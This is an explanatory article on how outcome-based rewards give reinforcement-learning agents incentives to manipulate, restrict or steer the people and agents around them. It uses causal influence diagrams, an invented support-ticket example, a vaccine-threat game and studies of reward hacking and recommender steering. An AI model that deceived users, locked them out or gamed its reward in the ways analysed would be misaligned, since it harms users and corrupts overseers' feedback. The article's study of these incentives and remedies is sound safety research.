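# Outcome rewards in shared environments and incentives to control other actors

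## Rewarding an agent for results that others help to cause

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes its situation, takes an action such as moving a game piece, recommending a video or sending a message, and then receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, which today is usually a large neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by a high sum of rewards become more frequent. The horizon is how far into the future that sum reaches. The reward does not separately measure how a result came about, so a high reward makes the agent's preceding actions more likely whether or not they caused the result.

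In many tasks, the result depends partly on other people or other AI agents. For example, a customer decides whether to close a support ticket, and a shopper decides whether to buy. The agent can get more reward by doing the task better or by changing what the customer believes, wants or is able to do. When such a change would increase its reward, the agent has an influence incentive. Some of this influence is welcome, since a good teacher also changes what students believe, want and can do. But deceiving customers, or leaving them no choice, may be easier than solving their problem.

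### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward is a training score for an end result, regardless of how the result came about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines it as a function that equals 1 if a verifier (a program that checks the answer) accepts the final answer, and 0 otherwise. A process reward is the sum of the scores that an overseer or a rule gives to each step, or r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T for a task of T steps. For a mathematics problem, an outcome reward depends on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the working.

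Developers like outcome rewards mostly because they are cheap. A program that can check the result returns the same score every time, instantly and for almost nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training language models, bases its advice on this point. The Chinese company DeepSeek adds in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that fixed rules are hard for the model being trained to manipulate or exploit. Outcome rewards also scale. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, describes a pipeline that turns past code changes from the website GitHub into exercises. Each exercise has tests that must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code, so no person has to grade the agent's attempts.

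A drawback of outcome rewards is that one score at the end of a long task does not show which step earned it. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that process rewards performed better for data-analysis agents, with 78.73% accuracy on the benchmark DABench, while the reward of the agent trained with outcome rewards alone stopped rising after about 200 training steps. But the judge of the steps is often a trained model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such judges can be biased, badly calibrated and open to gaming. It also states that outcome rewards are hard to game as long as the verifier is trustworthy.

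Tests of a coding agent usually examine only the final state of the files, not how the agent produced them. When the Qwen Team reviewed the runs of one of its models, it found that the model had fetched material containing the solution in 4.32% of them. Those runs passed the tests 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all runs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies the same problem using rules that allow or block an agent's use of tools, where the right reasons for each decision are known exactly. A verifier that checked only the decision chose wrongly between a faithful and an unfaithful explanation 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

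### Results that depend on somebody's decision

In those coding and access-control tasks, the shortcut involves files and rules, but when the result is a person's decision, the shortcut can be to influence that person. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose outcome reward is the satisfaction score that a simulated customer gives at the end of the conversation. The score depends on both whether the agent resolved the issue and the customer's final emotional state, so the agent can raise it by cheering the customer up even when the issue remains unresolved.

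Some AI companies also charge by outcome. OpenAI has begun to let some large customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as support conversations, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Intercom, a software company, charges $0.99 per outcome for its support agent, Fin. If a customer doesn't reply within 24 hours of Fin's last answer, Intercom counts the conversation as an "assumed resolution". That includes conversations that customers leave in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands them to a human. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. We can't infer from these billing rules how either company trains its models, but they illustrate how easily a business can come to count closed conversations as solved problems.

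A support conversation can close without the customer's problem being resolved, and some developers plan for this. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent at the company T-Tech whose training reward does not depend on whether the conversation closes. The reward depends on whether the agent's factual claims match the evidence it retrieved and whether they cover the verified claims in a human operator's reply. In a randomized test with about 17,500 conversations on each side, the new agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the older bot. The team also tracked how often customers made contact again within 48 hours. That rate was 28.9% with the new agent and 34.1% with the older bot, which is some evidence that the extra closures were not just customers giving up.

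An agent's reward can also depend on a human decision that the agent cannot influence. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping assistant on records of sessions that had ended in a purchase. The higher the assistant ranked the product the shopper had bought, the larger its reward. Because the purchases had already been made, the assistant could not influence them during this training. It could influence them if the developers later trained it on new purchases by shoppers it had advised.

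### An invented example: the support ticket

The following example is invented, numbers included. A support assistant earns a reward of 1 if the user closes the ticket within a day, and 0 otherwise. If the assistant does nothing, 10% of tickets close anyway, because the user fixes the fault alone. The assistant can do four other things:

- **Fix:** it works on the fault itself and repairs 60% of faults. Users close only the repaired tickets.
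- **Teach:** it explains the system, and users then repair 70% of faults themselves. Again they close only the repaired tickets.
- **Persuade:** it repairs 30% of faults and talks the user into closing 60% of the remaining tickets.
- **Restrict:** it repairs 20% of faults and, in 90% of the remaining cases, takes away the user's means of keeping the ticket open.

| Action | Faults repaired | Tickets closed with the fault still there | Expected reward |
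|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Fix | 60% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Teach | 70% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Persuade | 30% | 42% | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72 |
| Restrict | 20% | 72% | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.92 |

The outcome reward ranks Restrict first, then Persuade, Teach and Fix. A user with a broken router would rank Teach first and Restrict last. The company can produce the reward's ranking just by counting closures, even if nobody there wants users locked out.

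Adding a process reward does not necessarily help. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) works out when rewards for single steps leave the best actions under the outcome reward unchanged, and notes that potential-based shaping, a standard technique, guarantees this. The guarantee is useful in mathematics, but here it would keep Restrict ranked first. A process reward would help only if it changed that ranking. For Teach to come first, an overseer would need to deduct more than 0.22 from Restrict and more than 0.02 from Persuade. Other remedies change the outcome reward itself, either by crediting only the agent's own contribution or by removing the part of the reward that comes through the user.

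### Help, manipulation, restriction and side effects

Fix and Teach are both legitimate help, and Teach works by changing what the user believes and expanding what they can do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes the acceptable way of changing minds as rational persuasion, in which the persuader's goals are transparent, the facts and reasons are sound, and the person has room to reflect on them.

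Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving good reasons. It need not involve a lie. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and talks about real recent crashes. The assistant's Persuade action is manipulation if, for example, it plays on the user's embarrassment at having asked for help.

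Restriction limits a person's options and can leave their judgement intact. It includes blocking, locking out and creating dependence. The closest term in philosophy is coercion, which Carroll and colleagues, following an earlier definition, describe as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one. The victim still reasons well in taking that choice. Restriction is a little broader, since it also covers a user who never learns that there used to be a button for reopening the ticket. Carroll and colleagues see a similar power in a search engine that hides certain results from people who rely on it.

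Side effects are changes to other actors that earn the agent nothing. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a smart thermostat that changes how warm a house is, so that other appliances draw more electricity and the occupants dress differently. The reward does not include these effects, so training does nothing to limit them. One way to tell a side effect from influence that serves as a means is to imagine removing the effect on the other person and check whether the reward drops. Without the lockout, Restrict's reward falls from 0.92 to 0.20. If a repair happens to cut off a housemate's phone call, removing that effect does not change the reward. The test cannot tell help from manipulation, though, because Teach's reward also falls, from 0.70 back to 0.10, if the user learns nothing.

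Whether an action helps or manipulates a person can depend on whose purpose it serves. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that nudges a person to stand up. The nudge may well serve the person if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules on behaviour.

### Four criteria for manipulation

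Definitions of manipulation differ, and Carroll and colleagues sort them by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour, roughly, if the behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. Causal diagrams make this idea exact. Whether the incentive exists depends on how easily the system can influence people. In the ticket example, Persuade earns a higher expected reward than Teach only when the assistant can talk users into closing more than four sevenths (about 57%) of the unrepaired tickets. At 50%, Persuade's expected reward would be 0.65, and Teach would earn more. A more persuasive model can therefore have an incentive that its predecessor lacked, even under the same reward. The incentive also depends on the time horizon, since a recommender system cannot get a user addicted in one step but might over many.

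A system has *intent*, in this sense, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, whether or not it has an inner life. One possible test is to change how the world responds and watch whether the policy adapts. If users stopped falling for persuasion and the assistant switched to another way of getting tickets closed, that would be evidence of intent. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure intent, but they are wary of leaving it out of the definition, which would then cover a manipulative message that the system tried once, at random, during exploration.

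*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. On their account, someone who is aware of the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Asking users whether they are aware is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself can prompt a yes.

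*Harm* depends on whether the person would have been better off had the system not acted. Estimating how people would have changed without the system is more sensible than comparing them with how they were before, because people change anyway, often for the better. But someone must decide what "without the system" means, and for political opinions that choice is itself contentious. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it subverts a person's reasoning, but it does outcome harm only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. If the assistant tricks a user into closing a ticket and the fault then clears up by itself, the user has suffered only process harm.

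Some researchers would avoid these difficulties by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition is too broad. For example, a system that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster is meant to change what they believe, and would be useless if it did not.

### Incentives and learned behaviour

An incentive means that more reward is available, but training may not find it. Carroll and colleagues list several reasons why a system may never act on an incentive, including too little data, too little training and a policy stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the reward. If the support assistant never tries Restrict, it never receives the 0.92 and may settle on Teach. Manipulation can also appear without an incentive, because language models learn from human text in which people manipulate one another.

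Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has described a case in which a model did learn to exploit this kind of flaw in its reward. Part of the reward for its coding model, Composer, depended on the model's edits. Composer learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Asking is often the right response to an unclear request, but this reward favored asking no matter how often Composer did it. The rate of edits fell steeply until the developers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

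Training may not find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, trained an agent on a simulated telecom help desk where both the agent and the simulated user could carry out repairs. With a standard algorithm and an outcome reward, the early gains came largely from guiding the user through repairs, and the agent used its own tools less and less. There is nothing sinister in this guidance, which resembles Teach, but problems that needed the agent's own tools remained hard for it. When the researchers shifted credit towards useful steps and away from unhelpful ones, without changing the outcome reward, the average reward over the same 70 training steps was 0.50, against 0.20 for the standard method.

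## Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

A developer can often tell before training whether a reward leaves room for an influence incentive by drawing a causal influence diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Decision analysts first used influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used them to predict a machine-learning system's behaviour from its training objective. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) used these diagrams to define the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

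### Nodes and arrows

A diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node, usually a square, stands for the agent's choice. A utility node, usually a diamond, stands for reward, and no arrow leaves it. Chance nodes, usually circles, stand for the other relevant variables, such as a router's fault or a user's mood.

An arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. If the arrow leads into a decision node, the agent observes the first variable before it chooses. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, because it rules out a direct effect.

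The diagram contains no numbers. Calculating anything also requires a rule for how each variable except the decision depends on the variables with arrows into it, and probabilities for the outside factors the diagram omits. Everitt and colleagues call the diagram with these additions a structural causal influence model, and many such models can share one diagram. The agent supplies the rule for the decision node, which is its policy.

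In the invented support-ticket example, the decision is the assistant's action and the utility is whether the ticket closes. Four chance nodes lie between them: *repair* (whether the fault is gone), *knowledge* (what the user understands about the system), *willingness* (whether the user would close a ticket with the fault still there) and *means* (whether the user is able to keep the ticket open). The action can affect the reward by four routes:

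- action → repair → ticket closes
- action → knowledge → repair → ticket closes
- action → willingness → ticket closes
- action → means → ticket closes

The diagram needs two more nodes. One is the difficulty of the fault, which affects repair but which the assistant can't change. The other is a housemate's phone call, which the assistant's work may cut off but which has no arrow to the reward.

### The incentive in symbols and numbers

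An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its influence on X makes a difference to its reward. More exactly, it has the incentive in a situation o if, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here U is the total reward, E is the expected value under the optimal policy, and o is what the agent observes before deciding. X_d is the value that X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. U(X_d) is the reward when X takes that value, while the agent's actual decision still affects the reward through every path that doesn't pass through X.

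In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition with two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in all other ways. The agent has the incentive if the first copy affects the agent's reward.

The support assistant's optimal action is Restrict, with an expected reward of 0.92. The table below replaces Restrict with a different action on one route and keeps it on all the others. It assumes that the lockout works on 90% of unrepaired tickets, however many there are, and that persuasion works on 60% of the users who escape the lockout.

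| Variable | Action swapped in on this route | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Do nothing | 0.20 |
| Repair | Do nothing | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.91 |
| Willingness | Persuade | 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.60 = 0.968 |
| Housemate's phone call | Any | 0.92 |

The assistant therefore has an incentive to control means, repair and willingness, but not the phone call. The incentive to control willingness exists even though Restrict doesn't persuade anybody, because persuasion would raise the reward if the assistant could combine it with the lockout. The definition counts any change in the reward, whether an increase or a decrease.

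### The graphical criterion

We can make a first check without these numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

Half of the proof is short. If no path leads from the decision to X, the agent cannot change X, so X_d is the same as X. If no path leads from X to the reward, changing X does not change the reward. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal, so there is no incentive.

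The other half requires a model in which the incentive exists. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) builds a simple one. The agent chooses 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The reward then equals the agent's choice, so the best choice is 1. If X passes on a 0 instead, the reward falls from 1 to 0, so the agent has an incentive on X.

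Everitt and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that chooses posts for a user and earns its reward from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's later opinions. The path posts → influenced opinions → clicks meets the criterion, so the algorithm may gain by changing what the user thinks. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the algorithm could earn more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. Everitt and colleagues would break this path by rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones.

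The user's original opinions affect clicks too, but the posts can't change them, so the criterion excludes them. An older concept, value of control, includes them because it covers any variable that the agent would gain from setting at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object that this kind of definition overstates an agent's incentives. Under such a definition, a chess program would have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if the program had no way to do so.

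The criterion also implies that an agent's control incentives depend on how far ahead it is trained to optimize. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after that, and so on to the end of the task. *MONA* (2025) uses the theorem to prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every one of those states. The paper's training method optimizes one step at a time and adds an overseer's approval to the reward. An agent trained this way has a control incentive only on the state its action immediately produces and on that step's rewards.

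### What a path leaves open

A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has the incentive. If persuasion never worked on the support assistant's users, the diagram could still include the path through willingness, but the assistant would gain nothing from it. The criterion can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot confirm one. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the diagram admits it.

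The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Means and repair both lie on a path to the reward, but in the table, losing the influence on means lowers the assistant's reward by 0.72, while losing the influence on repair lowers it by 0.01.

Nor does the criterion separate help from manipulation, since the user's knowledge and the user's willingness both meet it.

Whether a causal diagram rules out an incentive can depend on how the system is drawn, and Carey describes a case where two reasonable diagrams of the same system disagree. In Q-learning, software learns to estimate the future reward of each action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole system as the agent and the real reward as its utility, the next state of the world lies on a path to utility. Another diagram could treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the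 agent, with the estimate as its utility. The next state is then a side effect, and the criterion finds no incentive to control it, even though the software and its influence on the world are the same in both cases.

Side effects can do harm without any such incentive. A recommender system might change users' preferences because the videos they already like to click on happen to be persuasive. Carey proposes a broader concept, the impact incentive, to cover such cases. A diagram admits one whenever the variable and the reward are both downstream of the decision, even if the variable has no effect on the reward, so the housemate's phone call would count.

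One variable can also be a proxy for another. Everitt and colleagues describe a model that predicts applicants' university grades. In their hypothetical group of students, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades. A model that is given the student's school but not their race will still make predictions that depend on race. Control incentives raise a similar problem. If the support company rewarded satisfaction scores instead of closed tickets, it might remove the path through willingness but open another through the user's mood.

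Finding an incentive is also not the same as finding a behaviour, since training may never reach the optimal policies that the definition concerns.

### From incentive to intention

When an agent influences someone, it may matter whether that influence was the reason for its choice. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use this idea to define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent if that action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

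In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He knows the fire will destroy the car but does not intend that, since he would still want to start the fire even if the car were going to burn anyway.

In symbols, suppose an agent follows policy π and could have followed π′ instead. It intends to influence the variables Y if

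E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U(Y_π)]

where Y_π means that Y takes the values it would have had under π. Y must also be minimal, so that no smaller set of variables would be enough. The full definition applies this test to particular outcomes in particular circumstances, which excludes outcomes that would have happened by luck.

Suppose the support assistant chooses Restrict over Fix. Fix earns 0.60, but with the same lockout as Restrict it would earn 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.96, more than Restrict's 0.92. By this definition, the assistant intends the lockout. It does not intend to influence willingness, because Restrict leaves willingness unchanged, and giving Fix the same willingness would not raise its reward. It still has an incentive on willingness, as the table showed.

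Ward and colleagues proved that intention has the same graphical criterion as the incentive. An agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a directed path from its decision to its reward, and for any such path there is some model in which the agent intends that outcome. Intention differs from an incentive in that it concerns why an agent chose its policy, rather than what optimal policies would gain or lose through a variable. Intention also depends on the agent's beliefs about the world, which may be wrong.

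Intention does not by itself show manipulation. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches anything addictive, and otherwise watches only what matches their taste. The recommender gets a reward of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. If it knows the user's taste, it can get the full reward either by matching that taste or by showing addictive content, and in both cases it intends the user to watch. If it did not know the user's taste, and comedy and drama were equally likely, guessing would get 0.5 on average while addictive content would still get 1, so manipulation would be the only optimal policy.

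Because it is hard to examine an AI system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. An observer secures the outcome in advance and checks whether the system changes what it does. This is a more exact version of the test Carroll and colleagues suggested. One application is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of a trained agent, the agent still ran to the end of the level. This suggests that getting the coin was not, on its own, the agent's reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course.

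The test is harder to apply to language models. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it complied. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognize what the instructions were for. The test works only if securing the outcome changes nothing else that the model responds to.

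### Manipulating the rival team's human

The graphical criterion assumes a single decision. With more than one, the incentive at each decision can depend on the others. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens at 9-9. The agent has an incentive to control the second digit only if it sets the first to 9, because otherwise the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is.

Other actors who make some of the decisions can also adapt to the agent. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that multi-agent influence diagrams, unlike single-agent ones, represent an adversary's decision as strategic too. The single-agent criterion can fail in such settings. Carey points out that if another player observes and responds to an agent's policy, the agent may be able to influence things by routes not shown in the original diagram.

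Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, work through a case with two teams, each made up of a human and an AI assistant. During a pandemic, the teams can make two types of vaccine. The human and the assistant on a team share the reward

R = θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of vaccines of each type and θ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly that team's human favours type one. The humans know their own preferences, but the assistants must learn them from what the humans do. Each human states a preferred type, and the assistants then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each.

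One of the assistants can also threaten to destroy all the vaccines. It gains from the threat because the rival assistant relies on the rival human to learn which vaccines to make. The rival human's best response is to give in and stop giving truthful feedback. In the diagram, the path runs from the threat to the rival human's statement, then to what the rival assistant learns, the vaccines it makes and the first team's reward. The first assistant changes the objective the rival assistant learns without altering its software.

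In an informal account with the same title, Ward (2022) defines a manipulation incentive as an incentive to influence another player's action in a way that leaves that player worse off. A threat can therefore count as manipulation even though it deceives nobody. If the influence leaves the other player better off, Ward calls the incentive a cooperation incentive. Unlike the graphical criterion, these definitions separate harmful from helpful influence, but applying them requires knowing the other player's reward.

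Manipulation also makes people's preferences harder to learn. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, by means that do not depend on the person's preferences, then the person's behaviour provides no information about those preferences. An assistant that cannot tell whether its human is being manipulated can face the same problem even when nobody is manipulating them.

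### The shared value prior

Ward and colleagues propose giving the assistants a shared value prior, a built-in assumption that all the humans want similar things. In the vaccine game, the assistants would assume that the two values of θ differ by less than a small number ε. Ward and colleagues find that the threat stops being worthwhile when ε is 1/18 or less.

The figure of 1/18 follows from the rewards. Making 50 of each type is worth 50 to both teams, whatever their preferences. Making 90 of type one is worth 90θ, which is more than 50 only if θ is above 5/9, or 1/18 more than one half. If the two humans prefer different types and their values of θ differ by less than 1/18, both values are within 1/18 of one half, so neither preference is strong enough to make 90 of one type the better choice. The first assistant can therefore learn what is best for its own team from an honest statement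 by the rival human, and a threat would destroy that information.

The vaccine game is a worked example, not an experiment with trained agents. The proposal has several weaknesses. The assumption may be false, in which case the teams may misjudge each other and fail to coordinate. Even if it is true, influencing the rival human may be worth more than learning from them. Some manipulation is also informative, since a person's response to a threat reveals something about what they want. An assistant that values information could interrogate the rival human to get as much of it as possible.

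The prior may also work only temporarily. Commenting on Ward's account, Rohin Shah objected that the assistant will eventually learn all it can about its reward and then start manipulating the rival human. Shah was also wary of relying on an assumption that might be false, especially for a temporary benefit. Ward shared that concern and was unsure about endorsing the prior, but suggested that an assistant might stay uncertain for longer if it modelled people's preferences as changing over time. Ward had not found a more robust solution, and expected agents in a world with many powerful actors to have incentives to manipulate one another.

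## When training turns the incentive into behaviour

Whether training turns an incentive to influence other actors into behaviour depends on whether the agent ever tries to influence them, how long its time horizon is, and whether an outer loop selects the trained systems with the best results.

### What the agent tries

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that the reward only evaluates behaviours the agent tries during exploration. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which each possible answer to a prompt either has a certain trait or lacks it. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common during training, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. Training could not change the frequency of a trait that no answer displayed.

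A behaviour that starts out rare can still become the most common one. Suppose the invented support assistant chooses Teach in 99% of conversations and Restrict in 1%, and each round of training scales each action's share in proportion to its reward. The ratio of Restrict to Teach then grows by a factor of 0.92/0.70, or about 1.31, per round, and Restrict overtakes Teach in round 17. If the assistant starts with Restrict in only 0.1% of conversations, this happens in round 26.

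### Short horizons and hidden incentives

An agent may also often try influencing others without learning to do so, because the reward comes too late to count in training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems with short horizons. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs. In one example, developers judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its accuracy by learning its users' tastes, but also by changing those tastes or driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

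An incentive to cause such a shift is *revealed* if the system would learn to pursue it given unlimited capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. If training counts only the current click, the incentive to change next month's users is present but hidden. Changing the training method can reveal it, even if the reward stays the same.

Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of switching to population-based training, which trains many systems side by side. In the inner loop, each system learns in the ordinary way. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst 20% with copies of systems from the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

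They used two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a system will almost certainly act on any incentive that training reveals. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The agent's horizon was a single step, so it should have learned to defect. Cooperation counts as failure because the agent is giving up reward now to improve its own future surroundings.

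Agents that learned in the ordinary way almost always passed. Agents in population-based training often failed, especially in large populations with short intervals.

The other test gave similar results. A system had to predict two random numbers that both averaged 0, so the best guess for each was 0. But guessing above 0.5 for one number removed the random variation from the other on the next step. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error, but it lowers the total error over the two steps if the other number varies enough.

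### Why selection reveals the incentive

In the prisoner's dilemma, the outer loop compares agents by their current reward, which depends partly on their previous moves. Cooperators usually have a cooperative past, so they tend to score well and the outer loop copies them, without any agent needing to plan ahead. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five cooperating agents that each earn 0. If one starts defecting, it earns 0.5 and the outer loop copies it. But it earns 0.5 only once. After that, its own earlier defection lowers its reward to −0.5, so selection favours the cooperators again.

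An outer loop can also reveal the incentive by optimizing over a longer period than the inner loop. When the researchers used an outer loop that maximized total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.

Even without an outer loop, a one-step horizon did not always prevent cooperation. A Q-learning agent came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly saw the rewards for cooperating after cooperating and defecting after defecting, which made cooperation look better than it was. These failures required a particular starting point, without which the agent always learned to defect.

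### Selecting recommenders by accuracy

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on an article. Users of that type then become more interested in the top article's topic. They also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much that article interested them. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict clicks.

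In each of 20 trials, the researchers trained 20 recommenders, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically collapsing to a single type within a few hundred steps. For the same accuracy, selection produced more change in users above 60% accuracy and less below it, which suggests that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive.

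Every recommender in this simulation changes its users by design. The experiment therefore shows that selection can increase the change, but not how large the effect is on real services.

Outer loops also occur outside population-based training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) notes that training can keep the instances of a model that earn rewards and drop the rest, and that customers give their next job to the instance that completed the last one. A support company might likewise try several assistants and each month keep whichever closes the most tickets. This could select an assistant that makes customers easier to satisfy the next month, even if each assistant's own training rewarded it for only one conversation at a time.

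### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that improves its surroundings then leaves them to the next learner, so it gains no advantage when the outer loop compares the learners.

In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented the Q-learning failures.

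In the news simulation, however, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change in users when combined with population-based training. One likely reason is that the copies of the service diverge, so recommendations that are good in one are poor in another. Context swapping also assumes that the copies do not affect each other, which would be hard to guarantee if they were groups of real people.

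### Models that change their own data

A model can also influence people when developers simply retrain it on new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a customer will default on a loan and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ for its loss, or prediction error. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data it helps to produce:

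PR(θ) = E_{Z ~ D(θ)}[ℓ(Z; θ)]

A model can reduce this risk by fitting the data better or by making the data easier to fit. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the first learning and the second steering.

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining a stable model on its own data therefore leaves it unchanged.

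The two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. A feature x is either 1 or −1. The model predicts that the coin lands heads with probability ½ + θx, while the real probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Here μ is the feature's own effect, and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the results for x = 1 are:

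| Model | Predicted chance | Real chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.333) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates. Its error is still lower, because the exaggeration makes the outcome itself more predictable.

In this example, ordinary retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248 in successive rounds, approaching the stable model at 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl) and the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm with sublinear regret converges to stability. Sublinear regret means that the algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

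A stable model can still influence people. In the coin example, it raises the chance of heads from 70% to 75%. A stable model can also be far from optimal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

An outer loop can favour steering here too. If a company tried the two models in the table on separate groups of customers and kept the one with the lower error, it would choose the one that exaggerates.

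### MONA: a short horizon with an overseer's foresight

A one-step horizon removes the reward for delayed benefits, whether they come from influence or from useful work. *MONA*, Google DeepMind's one-step training method, makes up for the lost reward for useful work by rewarding actions that an overseer expects to help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer thinks each step is a good idea. The overseer must not base approval on what happened after the action.

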